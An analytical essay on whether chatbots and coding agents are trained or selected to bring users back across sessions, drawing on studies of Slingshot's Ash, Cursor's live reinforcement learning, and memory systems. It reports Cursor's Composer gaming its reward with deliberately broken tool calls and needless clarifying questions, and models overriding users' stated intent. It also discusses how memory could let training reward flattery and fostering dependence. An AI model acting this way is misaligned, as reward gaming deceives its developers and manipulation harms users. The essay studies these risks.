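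The evidence here supports the optimists' view that people come back to a chatbot that serves them well, not just one that flatters them. Only two rounds gave convincing results on their own, and the change promoted in one of them, labelled "Honest over agreeable", raised next-day returns by 5.1%. Ash's final prompt also includes instructions to give practical help when users ask for it and to drop a subject when they ask.

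Besides measuring return visits, Slingshot barred any prompt that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy. In the fourth round, the sycophancy test ruled out one candidate that had an acceptable effect on returns but made 13.8% of messages sycophantic, compared with 2.7% for the current prompt.

### What happened when Slingshot trained on return visits

Slingshot has also included predicted return visits in the reward. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about what an Ash user would do after a reply, including whether the user would return within one, three or seven days. They combined 26 of the predictions, including all three about return visits, into one score for each reply. They then trained Ash's language model to prefer high-scoring replies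 to low-scoring ones.

Ash uses cross-session credit in a chatbot with real users. It is a small specialised product, and its practice is not evidence of what OpenAI does, but it shows that the method works on language models and not only on video feeds.

It also allows a direct comparison between selection and training. In simulated conversations, picking the best of eight replies at every turn raised the predicted return rate by 2.4 percentage points over picking at random. Picking the best of 64 raised it by 3.7 points. The most successful form of training on the same score raised it by 7.7 points, with no need to generate extra replies. The model that predicted returns is better at ranking versions than at estimating how much they differ, so the exact ratio between these gains means little. Still, training raised the rate more, even though selection acted on every reply and so had far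 more chances to raise it than a choice between releases would.

In a three-week A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group, a model trained this way raised the share of people who returned within a week by 2.6 percentage points. Its users also reported more insights and more positive feelings, and agreed with Ash more often. The total time people spent chatting did not change significantly.

Growing agreement is harder to interpret than the other changes. In the simulations, a score based only on whether users agreed with the chatbot raised predicted returns by 1.5 points, while a score based only on the three return predictions raised them by 0.8. The agreement score also led users to write shorter messages and disclose less. The simulations suggested that seeking agreement was an effective way to increase return visits, but the prompt "Honest over agreeable" won a live test of return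 visits on the same app. The live test deserves more weight, though it compared particular prompts and didn't search for the most effective kind of flattery.

Selection on every reply can also have a large effect in practice. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues used a reward model trained on user interactions to reject low-scoring replies from a social chatbot. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, retention rose by more than 30%. The underlying model, GPT-J 6B, was weak even then, which left a lot of room for improvement.

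### How selection can make a short-sighted learner invest

A company might train its model only on immediate reward to keep it from influencing users' later behaviour. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike tested whether selecting among models can undo that precaution, using a game in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

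| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next step's reward by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But the researchers set the discount factor γ to 0, so every learner should have learned to defect. Without selection, learners almost always did learn to defect.

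They then trained many learners in parallel and added an outer loop. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best-performing fifth, judged by their latest reward. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward and γ were unchanged. A learner that happens to cooperate gets a higher reward one step later, so the outer loop is more likely to copy it, including its habit of cooperating.

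The effect required large populations and short intervals between selections. The researchers tried 10, 100 and 1,000 learners, and larger populations were more likely to contain a few that cooperated unusually often. They also found a remedy, context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the game at every step so that another learner collects the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection, although with ten learners and selection at every step it still reached as much as 20%.

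A second experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing a user an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders to predict clicks and selected the most accurate every ten steps. Selection improved accuracy and also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Context swapping didn't help here. Because the researchers built these influences into the simulation, the experiment shows that selection can strengthen them, but not how strong they are in real life.

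These results complicate a safety proposal that relies on short-sighted training. *MONA* (2025) combines training on immediate reward with an overseer's approval of where an action is likely to lead. In a small test environment, ordinary reinforcement learning produced an agent that gamed the reward over multiple steps, while MONA produced one that learned the intended behaviour. A developer who trained this way and then repeatedly released whichever version kept the most users would restore some of the long-term pressure that the training had removed.

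### From a thousand learners to a few releases a year

Meta's releases resemble the outer loop in the prisoner's dilemma experiment, but with far fewer learners and rounds. Meta made eight releases in seven months, each chosen from perhaps a handful of serious candidates, whereas the experiment selected repeatedly among 100 or 1,000 learners. Meta also released V8 and V12, neither of which improved breadth, so it wasn't selecting very strictly.

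The news recommender is a reason not to rely too much on the numbers. Twenty learners were enough there, and the user base typically narrowed to a single type within a few hundred steps, or a few dozen rounds of selection. In the prisoner's dilemma, selection has to overcome ordinary training, which pushes every learner back towards defection between rounds, whereas nothing in the recommender's training opposed the narrowing of its user base. For a chatbot, this suggests that selection will struggle to preserve a behaviour that users dislike at first but later return for, because training on immediate ratings keeps removing it. Selection for flattery that people enjoy immediately would not have to overcome that training.

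A winning model also passes on less to later models at Meta than in the experiments, where the outer loop copied a winning learner's parameters exactly. Meta's training process starts from the general-purpose Llama 3.1 70B model and carries over an earlier release's chat logs, the annotators' rankings and the training recipe. Habits can still survive this way. In one test, Meta removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not raise the score. The policy's average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the policy was imitating earlier replies in the conversation histories.

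A/B tests can also select only for effects that appear during the test, so a seven-day test can't select for effects that take months. Suppose a release slowly makes people dependent over six months. When the company later tests a successor against it, users are assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups include people the old release has already made dependent. Their dependence raises return visits in both groups alike and doesn't favour either version. Random assignment works much like context swapping in this respect.

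The protection is incomplete because candidates resemble their predecessors. If a warm, flattering release has kept the users who enjoy flattery and lost those who don't, the next flattering candidate will be tested on people who already like its style, and a more candid one will seem cold to them. Krueger and his colleagues saw a related effect when they selected after every step. A learner that cooperated at one step had probably cooperated at the previous step too, so it tended to benefit from its own past behaviour, even though no interval was long enough to include both the loss from cooperating and the later reward.

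Selection could also become much faster. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports that predicted and actual rates of love reactions had a correlation of 0.95 across ten past model updates, and proposes using the prediction to help decide which changes to accept. A company with a similarly good predictor of return visits could compare hundreds of candidates without showing any of them to users. Slingshot's live tests already take only about two days each, and the agents' work costs about $66 a round, so a company could run more than 180 rounds a year one after another. At that pace, the number of rounds would no longer be much of a limit, but a two-day test would favour only changes that bring people back by the next day.

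## Do models updated continuously from live use learn from later sessions?

Meta released a new version of its model about once a month, and its staff studied the test results between releases. Cursor, which makes an AI-assisted code editor, has cut the cycle to hours. It gives users a new version of a model, records how they react, adjusts the weights and releases the updated model.

Cursor's fast update cycle trains a model on behavior across sessions only if Cursor scores each response by what the user does in later sessions. Even without such scoring, the cycle can look like training on many sessions, because today's users supply the data for a model that will serve them tomorrow. Cursor has described two live training systems, Tab and Composer, and most of the feedback in both arrives within an hour.

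### Tab's reward arrives almost at once

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. Whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, the model can show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) reports in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Bad suggestions break people's concentration, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate small model in 2022 to score each situation, and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to train Tab itself. In the simplified version of the reward that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion has

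expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only when p is more than 25%, so a model that maximises reward makes no suggestion below that. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would move the threshold to 40%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more there.

The training method needs on-policy data, which comes from the same version of the model that is being trained. After each update to the weights, Cursor therefore has to release the new version and collect users' reactions to it. In September 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jain notes that most other developers train on fixed datasets or paid raters' judgments and release a model every few months.

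The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. The score of a suggestion accepted today doesn't change if the programmer stops using Cursor the next day.

### Composer learns from reactions within the hour

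Composer is Cursor's agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to carry out a request. Much of its training involves no users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an engineer who worked on the system says that one training run of the agent covers an entire session, perhaps 50 turns, with a reward at the end. Such a run is much longer than the single reply of standard RLHF, but it still ends with the task.

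*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its Composer model on live use, because simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer quite well but not the programmer. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Most tasks are short, so Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit.

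In A/B tests on Composer 1.5, this training increased the persistence of the agent's edits in the codebase by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response delays by 10.3%.

A five-hour cycle allows more than 1,700 releases a year. If Cursor chose versions by return visits, that would be enough rounds for selection to have a strong effect. But Cursor uses coding tests to check each version before release, and Jackson and colleagues don't mention return visits at any stage.

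### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to exploit its reward. In the first, Cursor cleaned the data by discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly. Composer then learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and q is the chance of success. An honest attempt then scores 2q − 1 on average, while a broken call is discarded and so counts as 0, which is better whenever q is below one half. Tab can likewise avoid a penalty by staying silent, but Cursor had never meant to give Composer that option. Training can't reinforce a discarded example directly, but it does make failed attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, including broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

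In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question whenever an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Clarifying questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

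Both tricks avoided a penalty in the current task, and neither required planning for a later session. They are evidence that immediate rewards are enough to produce evasive behaviour, but they don't show that training credited behaviour for its effects in later sessions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because real users complain and each complaint works like a bug report. This is persuasive for tricks that annoy users, but less so for a model that gradually made programmers less critical. Those programmers would keep the model's edits for longer and complain less, and Cursor reports both of those changes as improvements.

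### How long does an edit have to persist?

Jackson and colleagues don't say how long after an edit Cursor checks whether it is still there. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz define a similar measure, Keep Rate, as the fraction of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the codebase "after fixed intervals of time", but they don't give the intervals either. Cursor has used such measures since at least November 2025, when *Improving agent with semantic search* reported that a better search tool raised code retention by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in codebases of 1,000 files or more.

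A check after ten minutes would usually fall within the same session, but a check after a week would cover several later sessions in which the programmer could have rewritten or deleted the code. If Cursor trained Composer on the result of that later check, Composer would be learning from what the programmer did with its code in later sessions.

A model updated in Cursor's five-hour loop seems unlikely to learn from later sessions. If Cursor waited a week to reward an edit, it could have updated the model more than 30 times by then, and the data would be far from on-policy. Longer delays are easier to use in A/B tests. Heule and Katz describe Keep Rate as a way to compare versions of the harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools, not as a training reward.

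Even after a long delay, rewarding code for remaining in place would differ from Kuaishou's reward for return visits. A programmer who stopped using Cursor the next day and never touched the code again would still count as a success. The reward would favour good code, but also code that is difficult to remove and code that nobody reads.

*The Pulse*, a newsletter from The Pragmatic Engineer, reports Cursor data showing that the share of developers who let agents commit code without a manual check rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. Code that persists in these developers' projects may do so only because nobody has looked at it.

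Cursor also tracks whether developers merge an agent's pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. In June 2026, developers merged 67% of pull requests from one-turn conversations and 59% from conversations with 12 or more turns. A merge can come days after the conversation, and the person who approves it is often a colleague who never spoke to the agent. A reward based on merges could therefore span sessions and do less to encourage the agent to flatter its user. Cursor hasn't said that it trains on merges.

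### Influence without credit

Frequent updates do create one connection between sessions. It shows up in the formula that Jain gives for Tab's updates:

∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a|s, θ) × R(s, a)]

Here θ is the model's weights, s is the situation (such as the current state of the code), a is the model's action and R is the immediate reward. The formula averages over situations, weighting each by how often it occurs, P(s). An update makes an action more likely if it earned a high reward in the situation where the model took it.

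The formula treats P(s) as fixed. In practice, yesterday's suggestions have changed today's code, and perhaps how much the programmer trusts Tab. If P(s) depended on the weights, the full gradient would have a second term:

E[∇ log P(s) × R(s, a)]

This term would give the model credit for creating situations where reward is easy to get, such as working with a user who accepts almost anything. Cursor's formula has no such term, so Tab gets no credit for making its users easier to please.

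The model still influences its later training, because it helps create the situations that the next batch of data comes from. Suppose careful programmers accept a kind of weak suggestion 20% of the time, trusting ones accept it 40% of the time, and Tab can't distinguish the two groups. If t is the share of trusting programmers, the average acceptance rate is 0.2 + 0.2t, which passes Tab's 25% threshold once t exceeds a quarter. At first only a tenth of users are trusting, and Tab doesn't show these suggestions. After months of good suggestions, a third are trusting, and training now teaches Tab to show the weak suggestions too, even though every reward arrived immediately.

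If training credited suggestions with reward from later sessions, it would also reinforce those that lose reward today but later make enough users trusting to make up for the loss. The live loop doesn't do this. Similarly, the short-sighted learners in Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's prisoner's dilemma rarely cooperated without selection.

Randomness in the model's choices helps prevent a suggestion from getting credit for the trust it creates. In similar situations, Tab sometimes shows a suggestion and sometimes doesn't, and trusting programmers are as likely as careful ones to be shown it. Their trust therefore raises the acceptance rate for every kind of suggestion, not just the kind that created it.

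The direction of the drift depends on how programmers respond to weak suggestions. If the suggestions irritate them, they trust Tab less, and it goes back to making fewer suggestions. If they start checking less, they accept more, and even weaker suggestions pass the threshold. Meta's releases have a similar loop, since it trains on chats with earlier versions, but its staff have weeks to notice a change. Cursor's five-hour cycle could run more than 140 times in a month.

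### A small model that trained every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested a loop like this for up to a simulated year. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, mostly finding and buying products in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and the updated model did the next day's tasks. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations with different judges and scored the models on shopping tasks kept out of training.

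When the judge was given the true outcome, the average score rose from about 13 out of 100 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached 55 by day 7 and fell to 27 by day 14. In a year-long version, the model was also given the user's comments, but its score peaked at 52 in the first week and ended the year at 5.

Kongsilp also trained a separate model to score the agent's attempts from the user's reactions. One version treated politeness as approval. It gave the top score to an attempt in which a shopper asked for loafers, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the agent learned from one to three such failures on the first night.

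A more cautious reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 reached with the true outcome. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or more with the true outcome, but Kongsilp does not settle what caused the decline.

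Across 97 two-week lives, those with more failures among their lessons ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). Part of this correlation is circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures. The first night is a fairer comparison because all the lives start at about the same level. Of the 20 lives that used a reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or below.

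The simulated users did not become more trusting or dependent, so the study isolates the model's influence on its own data. No judge used anything a user did in a later session, but small errors still compounded from one night to the next. Cursor is better protected against a sudden collapse because it pools a huge number of interactions and tests each version before release. Those tests would be less likely to catch a slow change in what users accept.

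Another of Kongsilp's experiments is closer to the problem of unread code. In a customer service test, customers couldn't see whether the agent had changed their booking, and they often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. About 80% of the conversations that the reader accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger of the two models completed fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered its score, to 13%, so false lessons can't explain the whole decline. Still, programmers who no longer read an agent's code are in much the same position as those customers, and their approval is weak evidence that the code is right.

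Older studies had more encouraging results with users' reactions as training data. Kongsilp cites machine translation work in which users' implicit signals were more useful than star ratings, and a 2019 chatbot that drew new training examples from its own conversations. But most such studies measured one or a few rounds of improvement, so errors had little time to build up.

### Longer tasks and narrower groups

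Cursor expects feedback to come later as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues wrote that users might return only every few hours or less often, and that Cursor was adapting its live training loop for this. They expected the feedback to be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging a finished result. Cursor had already reported that its long-running agents commonly worked for more than a day.

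When an agent works overnight, the user judges the result in their next working session, so training on that judgment would technically use feedback from a later session. But the user would still be judging a single piece of work. The agent would also have had no contact with the user in the meantime, so it would have had few chances to influence the judgment except through its final report.

Cursor's later announcements concentrate on these long tasks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a way to correct a specific mistake within a run of hundreds of thousands of tokens, and doesn't mention live training. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August (Cursor, 2026), and the editor became Grok Build on November 30 (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Cursor and SpaceXAI jointly trained Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers'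 interactions with agents. For Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs.

The other plan in the March post was to tailor Composer to particular organisations. A model trained on one company's reactions could learn that company's coding conventions and which kinds of mistake its developers tend to let through, whereas a model trained on everyone's reactions can learn only what works across Cursor's users in general. Because the company's model would keep working with the same developers, any change in their habits would show up directly in its next batch of training data.

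## Does memory let training reach from one session to the next?

A version of Composer tailored to one company would learn its developers' habits through changes to its weights. ChatGPT already adapts to individual people without such changes, because it can read notes about them from earlier chats. It can recall what worries a user, what she has decided and how she likes to be spoken to, and could use this to influence her over time. But only a reward that depends on later sessions would train the model to do this in order to affect those sessions, and a memory feature doesn't provide such a reward.

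Deciding what to write down is a special case because a note is of little use in the session in which the model writes it. Training that decision therefore requires a signal from later sessions. Memory researchers have developed methods for tracing later results back to earlier notes, which ordinary assistant training has not needed.

### What ChatGPT writes down

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement, describes two ways of writing memories. Saved memories, which date from April 2024, are short notes the model writes during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes up what seems useful. The 2026 version also updates its notes as time passes, so a visit to Singapore first recorded as planned is later recorded as past.

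According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the model searches a user's history only when relevant details are likely to help. It can draw on past chats, saved notes, uploaded files and connected accounts such as Gmail. Users can correct or delete what it remembers, but the summary they see may not include everything.

In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied whether users or ChatGPT decide what is saved to memory. They recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their data under EU privacy law and donated it. The data from 65 of them contained 2,050 saved memories. The researchers searched the user message before each memory for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "save", and found a request in only 84 cases. ChatGPT had saved the other 96% without a detected request.

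Keyword matching can miss a request for a lasting change, such as "from now on, answer in Italian," which uses none of the phrases, and can mistake a mention of a grocery store for a request. Still, *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its matching allowed for typos and covered four languages. Both studies looked at saved memories, whereas Dreaming doesn't depend on user requests.

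For manipulation, what the notes contain matters more than who asked for them. Dash and colleagues report that 52% of the notes recorded something psychological about the user, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of participants, although OpenAI's stated policy is to save sensitive details only on request. These shares are rough because GPT-4o did the labelling, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on the personal-data categories. Still, 84% of the notes followed directly from what the user had said.

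OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, respects preferences and keeps up with the passage of time. In one evaluation, the model earns a reward when its response correctly uses what it knows about the user from past sessions. The reward doesn't depend on what the user does next. OpenAI doesn't explain in the announcement how it trained the process that writes the notes. It says it may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models, if the user's settings allow it.

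### History as a means of influence

A user's history can considerably affect a model's response even when no later session is at stake. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) gave six models a conversation history and then an instruction that conflicted with it. The models mostly kept their earlier view of the user, and some acted on it by resisting the request or writing something different from what the user had asked for.

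Yang then tested the consequences in an experiment with 360 people. When the assistant wrote a suspension letter instead of a cancellation letter, 75% sent it, including 11 people who said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. When the assistant openly resisted, fewer people sent a letter, but the letters they did send matched the instruction. The experiment did not reward the models for users' later behaviour.

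Memory can also strengthen an incentive that exists entirely within one session. For example, a saved note that a user responds well to praise helps a model trained on thumbs-up clicks get the next click. OpenAI acknowledged in a 2025 post-mortem that memory can sometimes worsen sycophancy.

A company can reward a model for return visits even if the model has no memory feature, because it can link a person's sessions through their account. But training could teach such a model only general habits that bring people back. Memory would also let the model follow a different plan for each person and continue it from one session to the next.

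### How Memory-R2 gives credit across sessions

In *Memory-R2*, Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to keep notes on dialogues of up to 32 sessions. They split each session into chunks. For each chunk, the model first acts as an extractor, which picks out facts worth keeping, and then as a manager, which inserts, updates or deletes entries in a memory bank. Both roles use the same weights with different prompts.

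After the last session, a separate model answers questions about the dialogue with the help of the memory bank. Each question belongs to the session that contains the evidence for it. The reward for session t is

reward = accuracy on questions about session t − λ × excess size of the memory bank

Accuracy is an F1 score, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The size penalty discourages the model from copying everything into memory. A fact from session 3 adds to the reward only if it is still in the memory bank after session 32, so the weight update for a decision in session 3 depends on what happens many sessions later. Training therefore assigns credit across sessions, though not for anything a user does.

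The training method is a variant of GRPO, which Meta adopted. It compares each run's reward with the average for its group. This comparison is fair when every run starts from the same situation. With memory, the starting situations become increasingly different, because each run starts with the notes it made earlier.

For example, a user might mention in session 20 of two runs that she has moved from Leeds to York. Both runs correctly update her address, but the second had saved the old address twice in session 3, and one copy remains. When asked where she lives, the answering model finds York in the first run's memory bank and Leeds in the second's. The rewards are 1 and 0, so GRPO gives the session 20 decisions an advantage of +1 in the first run and −1 in the second, although the decisions were identical.

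Yan and colleagues address this problem by rerunning single sessions. During the full runs, they store a copy of the memory bank before each session. They then pick some sessions at random and run each several times from one stored copy. Because every rerun of a session starts with the same notes, differences in reward come only from decisions in that session. Training combines these comparisons with the ones over the whole dialogue.

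The local comparisons are fairer partly because they score the memory bank immediately after the session, before later sessions can damage it. Only the global comparisons still reward notes that last to the end.

Training also starts with short dialogues of up to 8 sessions, then moves to 16 and then 32, with each stage beginning from the best version of the model from the previous one. When the researchers trained on 32 sessions from the start, accuracy on validation questions peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27. By then the memory bank lacked more than 70% of the evidence the questions needed, and early mistakes had carried forward into every later session.

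After training on only two conversations, the finished system scored 50.6 out of 100 on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. Its closest predecessor scored 43.1. The curriculum mattered far more than the reruns. In tests with a larger answering model, the full method scored 49.7, compared with 46.6 for ordinary GRPO and 24.1 without the curriculum.

Similar systems use much the same reward. In *Learning to Remember*, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026) had a model build its memory before it saw the questions. They produced 16 versions of the memory, tested each on the same questions, and credited every note-taking session with the average result. The trained model averaged 75.9 across 13 benchmarks, against 59.7 for the same system without reinforcement learning.

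Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Memory Rubrics*, went further by adapting the credit to each user. Overwriting an old preference helps when a user's tastes change often but does harm when they are stable. A language model therefore compares successful and failed attempts for each user and writes a checklist of what good notes on that user require. When an attempt succeeds, training gives extra credit to the edits that fit the checklist. An attempt still counts as successful only if the final answer is correct.

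### What would change with a live user

Memory-R2 trains its agent on recorded dialogues, so what the agent stores in session 3 can't change what the user says in session 4. The incentive to manipulate users that Carroll and colleagues describe therefore can't arise.

The recording protects the user more than rewarding accuracy does. If the same agent also talked to live users, and training still rewarded it for answering questions about them, it would do slightly better with people who never changed their minds, because it is easier to keep an accurate summary of a predictable person. The incentive to keep users predictable would probably be weak, but a reward that looks harmless can cause harm when the user can react to the agent.

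A reward for satisfaction or return visits would make the incentive much stronger. Wang and colleagues' return-visit target for Pinterest is 1 if the user is active again within a set time and 0 otherwise. If this target replaced the accuracy score, a note that the user lives in York would be worth keeping only if it helped to bring her back. A note that she feels guilty about not finishing her novel might be worth more. Han and colleagues' checklists would become written accounts of what brings each person back.

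A method for passing such a reward back to earlier decisions already exists. The system in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations* keeps a buffer of its decisions to store notes. When a later response uses a note, the system passes that response's quality score back to the decision to store that note. A thumbs-up or a return visit could be passed back in the same way.

The local reruns would not work with live users. Yan and colleagues can reload a memory bank because it is a file, but a developer cannot return a person to her state before a conversation and try a different reply. The developer would have to compare different people, which adds statistical noise, or replace the user with a simulation that can also be reloaded.

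### Simulated users who react

Several studies from 2026 use simulated users for training. In *MultiSessionCollab*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) built simulated users who each work with an assistant on 20 problems, one per session. Each user has three preferences, such as wanting short answers with the main points at the end. When the assistant's help doesn't match these preferences, the user makes no progress and tells the assistant what to change.

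After each session, the assistant writes a reflection for its memory. Reinforcement learning rewards the reflection for covering every preference the user enforced in that session, as judged by a language model. Memory lowered one small model's success rate on the problems by 1.0% before this training and raised it by 3.4% afterwards. The reflection helps in later sessions, but its reward is determined before the next session starts. The simulated users' preferences are also fixed, so the assistant can learn but not change them.

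*PsychAgent* (2026) comes closer to cross-session credit. It describes an AI counsellor that sees a client over a series of sessions and aims to maximise total therapeutic effectiveness across them. Between sessions, the system picks the best of several parallel attempts at a session and trains the model to reproduce it. Because this selection happens one session at a time, a session gets credit for its effects on later ones only if the score used to pick the best attempt takes those likely effects into account.

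*MICA* (2026) trains a model for emotional support, where the aim is to change the user's state. Each reply alters the simulated user's state, so repeated attempts at the same conversation diverge from the first turn onward. This makes comparing them unfair, as diverging memories do. *MICA* avoids this problem by measuring how far the user is from a well-supported state after each turn. A reply gets credit for reducing that distance and for reductions later in the conversation.

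A good counsellor would score well on this measure. But if it counts people who are merely calm as recovered, the highest-scoring policy is just to soothe them, as it was with Alice and her diet.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) uses a more ordinary reward, the average rating a simulated user gives over the turns of one conversation.

| Study | Can the agent affect the user? | How far the reward reaches | What the reward measures |
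|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | No, the dialogue is a recording | Up to 32 sessions | Correct answers, less a size penalty |
| Zhang and colleagues | No, the text is fixed | Later question sessions | Correct answers and valid tool use |
| Mehri and colleagues | Behaviour yes, preferences no | One session | Preferences captured in a note |
| *PsychAgent* | Yes, the client's state evolves | All sessions as a goal, one at a time in selection | Therapeutic effectiveness |
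| *MICA* | Yes, the user's state changes | One conversation | Progress towards a supported state |
| *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* | Yes, the user replies and rates | One conversation | Average rating |

When the reward clearly spans several sessions, the user can't react to the assistant, while training with users who can react mostly limits the reward to a single session or conversation. *PsychAgent* is the partial exception. Combining a reward that spans sessions with a user who can react seems to require a simulated user whose habits change believably over weeks, more than a new idea. A model trained on such a simulation would learn to influence the simulated user, but it is uncertain how much of that would work on real people.

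### Learning from stored returns without training

Training usually credits an action for its results in later sessions by updating the model's weights. An agent with frozen weights can get a similar effect by recording how its past actions turned out and consulting that record before it acts. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent for websites and text adventure games.

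After each attempt at a task, a language model reviews what the agent did and gives every step a score. The system adds up the scores from each step onwards, discounted by γ, and stores the total with the situation and the action. When the agent meets a similar situation, it retrieves the closest records and works out two averages. V is the average return over all of them, and Q(a) is the average over those in which it took action a. It then adjusts the model's score for each action:

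new score = old score + β × (Q(a) − V)

A higher β gives the records more influence. The researchers prove that, for a given β, this rule best balances raising the estimated reward against staying close to the original model.

In one task, the agent had to find customer reviews on a shop's administration site. The unadjusted model gave the "Catalog" link a score of 0.90 and the "Marketing" link 0.70. In past attempts the reviews had been under Marketing, and using the records of those attempts changed the scores to 0.40 for Catalog and 1.40 for Marketing. If those were the only two choices, the chance of picking the right link would rise from 45% to 73%.

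The agent succeeded 51% of the time by its fifth attempt at each task in WebArena, a set of realistic websites, compared with 36% for the same model without a memory. On a held-out subset, it also beat WebRL, a system trained by changing weights, by 60% to 46%. The two used different base models, so the gap isn't due to the method alone. Running the agent cost about $290, while training WebRL cost about $9,900.

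None of this involved a user, and the returns stopped at the end of each attempt. But the rule works with whatever returns are in the store. In the invented example of the user with the angry letter to her brother, the candid answer scored 0.05 higher that day, but the answer that fosters dependence scored 0.13 higher over two sessions with γ at 0.9. Suppose the store holds equally many records of each answer, β is 10, and the model starts with no preference. The assistant then chooses the answer that fosters dependence 38% of the time if the recorded returns include only that day's reward, and 79% of the time if they also include the next session's. The model's weights are the same in both cases, and no training run has taken place.

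Such an agent doesn't need access to the model's internal scores. Li and colleagues also tried putting the retrieved records into the prompt as text. On the two sites where they tested this, the text version kept about 70% and 83% of the improvement over the agent without memory. Product memory also reaches a model as text in its context.

With this method, the agent can choose only among actions that the base model proposes, so it can't discover a form of manipulation that the model would never suggest. It also depends on the reviewer's scores, so it will learn the wrong behavior if the reviewer credits the wrong step.

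*Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) extends the idea, again with frozen models. An agent attempts the same task many times and keeps numerical credits for its actions. The objective is the average score over the final attempts, so an early attempt is useful mainly for what it contributes to later ones. There is no user for the agent to influence.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes the system closest to a personal assistant. For each user, the system keeps a list of numbers that lasts from session to session and determines which notes the model retrieves. The reward comes from the user's next message, where words such as "thanks" raise it and words such as "redo" lower it. In tests with simulated users, the system solved about as many problems as a strong alternative, with less effort from the user.

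The reward here is immediate, so the system gives no credit for what happens in later sessions, but each update lasts. Because thanks count as success, the notes that become most prominent over time may be the ones that help the model please the user, even if they don't improve its advice.

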